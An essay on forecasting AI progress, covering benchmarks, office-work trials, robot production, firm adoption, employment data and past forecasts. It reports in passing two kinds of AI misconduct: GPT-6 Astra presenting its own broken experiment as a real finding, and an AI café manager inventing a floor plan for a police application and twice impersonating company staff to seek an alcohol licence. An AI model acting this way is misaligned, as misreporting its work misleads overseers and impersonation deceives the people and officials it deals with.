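AI's abilities now extend well beyond code into mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists two of the results from 2026. One is computer-verified progress, which AI helped to make, on the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalisation of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for generations, so results like these suggest that AI can find ideas that people missed. But mathematics, like coding, has an advantage that most professions lack, because software can check each step of a proof.

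Skill at maths and skill at software don't rise exactly together, either. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's maths index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took first place on a benchmark of eleven professional fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, but calls it bad at software engineering. Evidently a model doesn't have to be the best programmer to be the best at other professional work. That makes a long gap between automated coding and general AI look less likely, unless the model is this broad because companies trained it separately in each field.

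Perception is a clearer weakness. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to about 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text. The questions were based on ones that at least one model had already got wrong, so the figures exaggerate how often AI fails at simple things in general. The best five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, which suggests they lack consistency more than ability.

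Other tests found failures that look more like missing abilities. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models each had three tries at 2,876 visual questions. All eight failed every try on 16% of the questions, and on 62% of the counting questions. These figures exclude GPT-6 Astra, which was added later and came first in about half of the 21 abilities tested. Even then, the best scores by any model for reading text in images and for visual reasoning were around 50% or below. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined the causes of 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual tasks. Errors in perception caused 53% of the failures, and errors in abstract reasoning caused only 5%. Most of the rest came from failing to infer something that the scene implied.

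But perception doesn't lag everywhere. *FlowBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did better than people on questions about distances and positions in real scenes after something had moved. It correctly answered 94% of questions about relations such as which of several objects was closer, compared with 87% for people. On harder questions, such as how many objects lay within a given distance, it scored 86% and people scored 71%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only rough.

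### Office work that nobody can mark automatically

Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, which is closer to an ordinary office job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, which Epoch AI marked by the standards it applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back, so this result doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the job.

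The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Its code had run, but there was no automatic test to show that the experiment made no sense. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic even after seeing many examples of Epoch AI's style. However, Hong and colleagues had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard.

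Ethan Mollick (2026) reports a better experience in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas, chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce a first issue. He said he would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester, but he stopped before finding out whether the AI could run the business.

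Mollick also had the AI rebuild a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game. The AI fixed each problem within minutes of his complaint, but he had to find every problem himself. He calls this "almost" AGI, by a definition that covers only intellectual tasks done at a computer. His trials and Epoch AI's suggest that AI can do much of the work outside coding but often fails to detect its own mistakes.

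### Must each missing ability wait for its own breakthrough?

People who expect a long gap after automated coding can argue as follows:

1. Most jobs require abilities that matter less for easily checked code. They include learning on the job, learning from few examples, judgment and perception.
2. Practice on easily checked tasks doesn't produce these abilities.
3. Researchers will therefore have to make separate advances to supply them.
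4. Nobody knows how long those advances will take, and automated coding won't bring them much closer.

Learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, is a good example. A model normally stops changing when its training ends, so it loses what it learns during one task unless it leaves notes for the next. Employees spend months learning how their organisation works. METR's time horizons mostly leave out this knowledge, because METR compares AI with people who are new to a project. METR therefore warns that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Greenblatt mentions that developers could keep training a model while it works, though this has some drawbacks.

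Data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, matters more when work is hard to check automatically. A model that needs a million attempts to learn a programming skill can make them, because a computer can check each one. A manager makes far fewer decisions, and some take years to prove right or wrong. If AI could learn from as few examples as people do, the lack of automatic checks would matter much less. Better data efficiency might therefore do more than any other advance to narrow the gap between AI's ability at coding and at other work.

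*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gives some reason to doubt premise 2. A researcher asked twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. Measured against the researcher's list of 14 requirements for a correct solution, the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. But almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The attempts from 2023 were so poor that an automatic check could hardly have distinguished better ones from worse, and the task would have looked uncheckable. Judgment may be improving unnoticed in the same way. However, the task was mostly code with a known answer, and nobody can write such a list for a research idea before knowing whether it is any good.

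Those who expect a short gap reject the argument in two ways. One group accepts that AI lacks important abilities but expects automated research to supply them. For this to happen, an AI that masters coding must soon master AI research, and automated researchers must be able to solve the remaining problems at a computer within months or a few years. AI 2027 reasoned this way when it allowed human researchers about five years for a problem such as learning from far less data, then divided that time by the speed-up from automating research.

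| Time the advance would take without AI | If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast | If AI makes progress 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | About 3 years | About 2.5 months |
| 30 years | About 18 years | About 14 months |

The lower speed-up, 1.7 times, is the AI Futures Project's estimate of Anthropic's pace this autumn, and the higher one, 25 times, is what AI 2027 assumed for a Superhuman AI Researcher. At 25 times, even a very hard problem delays general AI by little more than a year, while at 1.7 times the delay depends mainly on how hard the problem is. Teams can work on several missing abilities at once, so the gap lasts until the slowest one is developed. But dividing research time by the speed-up works only for research that AI can do at a computer. If someone first has to collect years of data from hospitals or courts, as Karthik Tadepalli's objection implies, faster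 research won't make that data arrive sooner. The second requirement therefore seems the weakest of the three.

The other group thinks larger models and more varied training will make separate advances unnecessary. They see the missing abilities as matters of degree and think AI can often substitute for them, for example by using written notes for memory or extra thoroughness for good judgment. *FlowBench* offers some support, since the leading models beat people at judging distances without any special component for three-dimensional vision, although it couldn't establish whether scale, data or something else was responsible. The makers of SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning that includes trick questions, used to claim that ordinary people outperformed every model. They have since crossed that claim out, though their human score of 83.7% came from only nine people. In *The Epoch Brief*,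 Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the best models at first had trouble beating *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game, but half a year later won more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty. This is weaker evidence about work that is hard to check, because a game has a clear result.

Future results could count against each position:

- *Separate advances are necessary.* This would look wrong if models met Epoch AI's employee standard on open-ended tasks without training aimed at those tasks, or if a model built with today's methods learned a job over several months as well as a new employee does.
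- *Automated research will supply the advances.* This would look wrong if AI did nearly all the research at a leading company while judgment and perception improved no faster than before. By then the gap would be well under way. An earlier warning would be a widening difference between progress on easily checked tasks and progress on the rest. METR's main figure for Anthropic can't show this, because it merges many benchmarks into one number.
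- *Scale and varied training are enough.* This would look wrong if larger models stopped improving at hard-to-check work, or improved only in fields where companies had built practice tasks or paid experts to mark the results. The benchmark that GPT-6.2 Astra topped is a poor test of this, because it covers valuable fields where companies have the most reason to train. Work that AI companies have largely ignored would be a better one.

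## How long from general AI to the automation of most jobs?

Before an AI with all the abilities discussed so far could replace workers, employers would have to buy it, learn to trust it and reorganise around it. The law would have to allow this, and manual work would also require robots. Two forecasters who agree on when general AI will arrive can therefore disagree by decades on when most people will lose their jobs to it.

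Today's AI already shows such a delay. Epoch AI gives the example of GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark on which models matched industry experts with little effect on the economy. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time on well-defined computer tasks from 44 professions. By July 2026, Wiblin reports, graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, though the later graders were AIs, which may overstate the model's performance.

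### Physical work

A company can copy software in seconds, but it has to build every robot. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. Billions of people do physical work, so demand for them would be almost unlimited, and the pace of automation would depend on how fast robot factories and their suppliers could grow.

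Suppose, for illustration, that factories build 100,000 such robots in the first year and double their output every year. The total reaches 100 million after 10 years and a billion after a little over 13. If output triples every year instead, the total reaches those levels after about 7 and 9 years. The real delay might be shorter, because one robot could replace several people if it worked day and night, and robots could help build the next factory, but it would still be years.

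Even forecasters who expect general AI soon allow for this. Ajeya Cotra's median for parity in AI production is mid-2032, two and a half years after her median for parity in AI research. Ryan Greenblatt's is late 2034, nearly four years after his median for research. Such differences between medians overstate the typical wait, however. Greenblatt's production milestone, as he defines it for Redwood Research, includes mining, construction and manufacturing, and requires factories that run without people. He allows a short period for converting existing robots and plants to the new work.

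Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that she expects the second step to be quick. She thinks that by the time AI has surpassed human researchers, it will learn new skills, including how to control robots and make chips, from far less data than today's systems need. The remaining work would mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. Timothy Lee, who debated her in Asterisk, believes that AI able to sustain itself without people might never arrive.

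Manual jobs could continue after both of these production dates, because people still add a lot to output at parity. The milestones also concern the industries that supply AI, which would probably get robots first because they have the most to gain. Plumbers could have plenty of work for years after chip factories are fully automated.

Safety may slow automation further. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand real-world driving only as far as safety allowed at each stage. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long wait shows how much data AI needed, and future AI may need much less. This is a good answer about learning, but proving safety could still be slow, because a regulator who wants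 to see millions of miles without a serious accident has to wait for the cars to drive them.

### Adoption by firms

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for a long delay in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, but slowly, however fast the models improve. Narayanan updated the argument in a talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, transcribed as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He describes four stages: better models, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to suit the technology. He says the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

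His main precedent is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power and changing nothing else, which didn't work. The gains came once they realised they could send power wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around an assembly line. That also took new ways of training and hiring workers, and new labour laws, and the whole process lasted 40 years. Steam was slow too. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's 19th-century benefits came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

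One obstacle for firms that want to replace workers with AI today is reliability. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time is useful if it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, because an employer can give it those and keep the rest for people. If it might fail at any task, somebody has to check all its work. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb describes a case between these extremes, in which a model with a 50% success rate on a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Narayanan's team found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

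Cost seems to matter less. Wiblin cites an analysis of METR's tasks in which AI, on the tasks it could do, cost about 3% as much as a person, and this share had not risen as the tasks got longer. Narayanan lists other obstacles, such as connecting AI to a firm's existing systems and supplying it with knowledge that professionals have never written down. Somebody also has to decide what work is worth doing and answer for the result. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) gives this as the main reason that automating the middle of a job, where someone carries out a decision, leaves so much of the job in place.

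Some of these obstacles would disappear with general AI. An AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work would have to be about as reliable as they are. It should also be able to learn a firm's unwritten habits, as a new employee does. Reorganisation and law would still be obstacles, and the electrification of factories is a much better precedent for these than for problems with reliability.

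The length of this delay also depends on when general AI arrives. Narayanan thinks firms will overcome the obstacles within a couple of decades even if models stop improving, because the economic potential already exists. If general AI arrives in 2045, firms will have spent 20 years preparing, whereas most will have barely started if it arrives in 2028. A short gap between automated coding and general AI could therefore mean a longer wait between general AI and the loss of most jobs, unless AI speeds up firms' reorganisation.

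Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about AI itself have done worse than their predictions about jobs. A September 2025 guide to their essay, "AI as Normal Technology," said the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and conceded that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if that happened. METR's autumn estimate that AI was already responsible for much of Anthropic's acceleration makes "nowhere close" hard to defend. In July 2026, Narayanan also said that AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which counts against his claim, at least where a computer can check the answer. But he had already argued that self-improving AI would not by itself put people out of work, and nothing has yet tested that argument.

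### Erdil's twenty years

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, arrives at a similar timescale from revenue growth. He estimates that people who could work remotely earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and assumes that AI will have taken over their work when the AI industry's annual revenue reaches that level. He measures revenue by the sales of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips. If those sales had kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would have reached $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

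Erdil doubts they will, because such fast growth rarely lasts. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but grew about ten times more slowly after the crash. His preferred forecast assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, which gives a median of about 20 years for the automation of all remote work and a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

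AI companies earn revenue only when customers pay to use AI, so Erdil's date covers adoption as well as ability. It is closer to a forecast of when remote jobs could be automated than of when a laboratory will build general AI. His date differs from the AI Futures Project's partly because the two forecasts have different end points.

Revenue grew much faster in 2026 than Erdil allowed for. In July, Wiblin reported that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had been growing at a rate of eightfold a year and was on track to exceed $200 billion a year by the end of December. Reaching $20 trillion from there takes between six and seven doublings. With Erdil's slowdown, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The total is then about 23 years if the first doubling takes a year, but about eight years if it takes four months, as it would at the pace Wiblin describes.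 A forecaster can therefore accept Erdil's slowdown and still get a much earlier date by starting from the 2026 figures.

Six months of rapid growth may not last, though, and these are two companies' sales rather than Nvidia's. Revenue also doesn't show whether AI is replacing employees, because a firm might lay nobody off and still pay a great deal for AI that makes its employees faster.

Erdil's other argument is that chips will be in short supply. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power, at first, as the brains of the people it replaces. By his estimate, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 were equivalent to about 4 million human brains. Wiblin says the world's available computing power is tripling every year. At that rate it would match all 8 billion human brains around the end of 2031, far earlier than Erdil expected. But chipmakers' stock of the machines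 that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year, and Wiblin expects growth in computing power to slow around 2030, when AI will already be taking a huge share of all the chips made. The shortage could therefore begin just as general AI arrives, if it arrives when the AI Futures Project expects.

Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil to automate all work, also expects this to take until about 2045 or later. But *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) found that every forecaster FutureSearch tracks who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date.

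### Law and public resistance

Laws can keep people in jobs even where AI does the work better. Narayanan notes that regulation often bans productive uses of today's AI, in many cases for good reasons. New medical treatments need clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and last 10 to 15 years. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

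Narayanan and Kapoor want people to use this delay deliberately. They argue that societies can keep humans accountable for important decisions through liability law and professional rules, and that this would control AI's effects more dependably than trying to slow its development. Narayanan also expects a stronger political backlash if AI researchers accept that machines will take over their own work.

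The AI Futures Project thinks laws will stop holding back automation sooner. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and suggests that superintelligent AI could help persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is speculative, and a government could as easily use AI to enforce its rules better.

Legal protection may also save fewer jobs than it seems. If the law requires a lawyer to sign a contract, a firm still needs a lawyer, but one partner using AI might do the work that used to take a partner and five juniors. Such rules protect people who already have a licence and clients better than they protect newcomers.

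### Could general AI shorten its own delays?

The AI Futures Project replies to *AI as Normal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace of adoption and cautious institutions follow. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. People can consult a chatbot much as they would a colleague, so an office doesn't have to reorganize before they start.

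Narayanan and Kapoor think people who cite such figures confuse having access to AI with depending on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for some this meant transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The two sides are counting different things, and neither count shows how much work doctors have stopped doing.

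A better argument for a short delay is that general AI could do much of the work of reorganizing firms to use it. That work is done by managers, engineers and consultants, and an AI that can do nearly all cognitive work could do their jobs too. Once one copy had learned to run an insurance office, its owner could run as many more copies as the available chips allowed, whereas each human manager has to learn the job separately. New companies could start with hardly any staff and undercut the old ones, which would then have to change or close. None of this was possible with steam or electricity, so their history may be a poor guide to how long firms would take to adapt.

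A few small trials have tested AI as a manager. The company Andon Labs put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, and Wiblin describes how they were doing in early July 2026. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It also invented the floor plan for that application, twice impersonated Andon Labs employees to try to get an alcohol licence, and bought 120 eggs even though the café couldn't cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

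Most cafés opened by people also fail, and models have improved since the trials. The trials show that AI in mid-2026 couldn't reorganise a bank. They are evidence about how far away general AI was, because an AI that can't manage a café isn't general AI. They provide little evidence about how long it would take to automate most jobs once general AI exists.

### What has happened to jobs so far

Generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and 88% of organisations use AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers evaluated AI's attempts at thousands of text-based tasks from real jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter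 of 2025. If the trend continues, AI's success rate on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, though only at a minimally sufficient quality. AI improved gradually across many tasks at once, which should give workers more warning than sudden leaps in one field after another.

Employment has changed much less, even in the jobs that seem most exposed to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Federal Reserve economists, who found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. The study leaves out self-employment, so part of the slowdown may be due to engineers starting their own businesses.

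AI has also led to layoffs without taking over the work of the people laid off. Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, both laid off workers after AI reduced demand for their services. This has happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automation eliminated only one of the 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, the lift operator, but many others, such as the telegraph operator, disappeared because new technology made the service obsolete. Companies that sell AI, such as IBM and SAP, have also announced layoffs because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard those as ordinary restructuring, in which a company moves jobs to its fastest-growing products.

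Narayanan gives two examples of jobs that have survived capable AI for years. About ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years. Radiologists now use AI enthusiastically, and their numbers have grown. AI translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, and the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. When a service gets cheaper, people buy more of it, which can make up for the labour saved. This extra demand protects jobs only while some of the extra work still needs a person, so it is less reassuring about general AI than about today's AI.

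Layoffs are poor evidence for or against an effect of AI on jobs. Since March 2025, companies reporting mass layoffs to New York State have had to say whether AI was a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor found that by late May 2026 only Nespresso had cited AI, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected. Yet in a survey they cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble.

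Another survey asked more than 1,000 executives around the world about job cuts. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use, but 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39% had made smaller ones. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe the hype. Workers can therefore lose a job before any AI can do it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite research showing that AI reduces employment mainly through slower hiring, which layoff figures miss. The first people affected are then those looking for a job, especially their first.

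### The job losses each view predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor think no single announcement from a lab would put large numbers of people out of work. Erdil expects a long period in which AI takes over many kinds of remote work, followed, perhaps much later, by very fast growth once the automated economy can reinvest its output in more chips and factories. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median date for US economic growth above 5% a year as 2055 to 2060. Cotra and the AI Futures Project expect most of the change to come quickly, after AI has automated AI research.

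| If this is right | Office and other remote jobs | Manual jobs | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption takes decades | Duties change and hiring slows, field by field. Total employment may hold up | Change at least as slowly | Fewer openings for people who only carry out instructions |
| Spending on AI sets the pace | Go gradually over about 20 years, with no field far ahead of the rest | Go faster once broad automation speeds up growth | AI revenue approaches the total wages of remote workers |
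| General AI removes most of the obstacles | Change little at first, then many go within a few years | Follow some years later, as robot production grows | AI does nearly all the research at a leading company |

Slower growth in software employment fits all three rows, because each allows for small effects at this stage. The third row differs from the others in how much warning workers would get. If adoption takes decades, someone who plans to retrain when layoffs begin in their field would probably have years to do it. If general AI removes most of the obstacles to adoption, they might have only months, and many other people would be retraining at the same time.

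## How well have forecasts of this kind done?

Nobody can score forecasts of the gap yet, because AI has not fully automated coding. Some forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue and coding ability have reached their target dates, and by late 2026 many of these had underestimated progress. The AI Futures Project has one of the fullest records, because it publishes its revisions and the reasons for them.

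### One team's revisions

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published two models, whose medians for a superhuman coder were 2027 and 2028. Eli Lifland's own median was 2030, because he expected that the models had left something out. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), also from the group, traces his and Daniel Kokotajlo's medians for general AI back over several years, and the group has continued the series since.

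| Forecast made in | General AI, Kokotajlo | General AI, Lifland | AC, Kokotajlo | AC, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

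In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Lifland's median forecast for the Automated Coder (AC), an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

The move to later dates at the end of 2025 had little to do with AI's performance. At median settings, one version of the April model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the December model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the five years down roughly as follows:

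- *Two years* came from expecting less help from AI before it can do all the coding. The old model had ignored the way software improvements get harder to find. It had also overestimated how useful half-capable AI would be, partly because of a bug.
- *One year* came from projecting slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff.
- *One year* came from including experiment compute, which the old model had left out.
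- *One year* came from new estimates of other settings. About seven months of this was because AI's 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than expected.

About seven months of the five-year change clearly came from observing AI progress, and most of the rest came from correcting the model. Newspapers including the *Guardian* made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the old forecast's most likely year with the new forecast's median.

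New evidence played a larger part in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 after several new models kept to the faster trend. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. He based that change on how much Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not on a measurement. At a steady four months per doubling, the lower requirement alone brings AC forward by about six months.

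In August, the group added uplift and revenue to its methods. The agreement between the resulting dates was weaker evidence than it looked, because Lifland had seen what the simple uplift model produced before he chose his settings for it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views.

The December 2025 corrections were sound, but the dates they produced now look too late. The old model exaggerated AI's early help, which may have offset other errors that made predicted progress too slow. If so, correcting only the exaggeration made the forecast worse. The April 2025 dates could still prove too early, since no AC has arrived.

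### Filtering a model by new evidence

The group's model had assigned almost no probability to the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, so the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new evidence.

For each simulated future, the model draws a value for every uncertain setting, such as how fast AI gains research taste, and uses those values to work out a history. In Kokotajlo's version, a speed-up of 1.7 had less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 400 of 10,000 histories would have remained after filtering for it. Those histories tend to have settings that make AI improve quickly, so their later milestones also come early.

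Adding the requirement of a speed-up of 1.2 in May moved the dates later, because it ruled out many histories in which AI's contribution had risen more steeply to 1.7.

Filtering is a legitimate way to learn from evidence, but it assumes that the model is sound and that reality was one of its unlikely cases. Suppose a reader initially gave a 90% chance that the model was sound and a 10% chance that it was built too slow. A speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 40% chance if it was too slow. Seeing that speed-up would raise the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is too slow from 10% to about 53%. A model that likely to be faulty is a poor basis for a precise date, even after filtering.

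Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in both the model's settings and its structure but did not settle on a cause. One of the causes they most suspect involves coding by AI that is close to the AC standard. Brendan Halstead had listed some other weaknesses in August. The model's figures for computing power and staff dated from the previous December, and he had since come to expect more investment. The model also left out a rumoured backlog of pretraining improvements, which could have lifted progress above trend in 2026. Either problem would make the model's forecast of progress too slow.

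The measurement could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of it, AI's own contribution could be from 1.24 to 2.6, and a contribution near the bottom of this range would have been much closer to the model's forecast. Tadepalli suspects that METR gave too little weight to experiment compute, which a sensible company would increase as its researchers became more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, doubling the growth of experiment compute makes overall progress about a quarter faster with no extra help from AI. If Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster in this way, the August forecast was less wrong than it seemed and the November revision went too far.

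### How other forecasters did

By 2026, AI had also progressed faster than most other forecasters predicted. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions from roughly the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd also underestimated progress, although he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

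| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
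| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054. Todd: 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

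Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 10% to 20% takes the same time as going from 2% to 4%, although it looks like a much bigger jump.

The record for 2025 alone is more balanced. Epoch AI scored the predictions that 421 people had made for the end of that year. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right on a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning problems. They expected too little on cybersecurity tasks (62%, against an actual 82%) and too much on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software (88%, against 80.9%). Their largest error was on the combined annualised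 revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they predicted would be $16 billion and was $30.4 billion. Most of these people already expected AI to advance quickly, which may explain why their FrontierMath forecast was more accurate than that of Todd's panel.

Even experienced forecasters were surprised by AI progress in 2026. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421, predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by December, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The longest at the time was about five hours. By February, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, and Cotra, reviewing her forecast on Planned Obsolescence (2026), raised her year-end estimate to over 100. METR's measurement was very noisy, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she relied more on the results for individual tasks. The model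 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours at least once.

*AI 2027* has held up better than most, though its timeline was too fast overall. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the pace of each measure with the scenario and found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. The group's estimate in August 2026 was 70–90%. OpenAI's revenue ran slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%.

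These grades depend on which forecast is used for comparison and how progress is measured. By early 2026, time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path in a graph the group had published, which contained an error. The results for uplift, AI's effect on progress, have swung even more. In August the group thought uplift was well behind the scenario, and in November it put uplift five months ahead. AI had improved in between, but much of the swing probably comes from how people estimate uplift.

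### Forecasts that came too early

The forecasts Todd reviewed come from a recent period of unusually fast progress, which makes optimists look good. Older optimists did worse. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project nevertheless thinks that forecasts like his, which compare computers' power with the brain's, have a surprisingly good record. It also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who has given it even odds of arriving by 2028 since 2001. But neither date has arrived, and people mostly remember old forecasts that later start to look right.

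Leaders of AI companies have also missed dates. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and six months later that was not true of most companies. Todd thinks the leaders' errors have been small. His rule is that what they expect in six months takes six to 18 months. The rule may work for coding, where the leaders see their next models before anyone else, but it may still fail for general AI, where they have to guess about unsolved problems.

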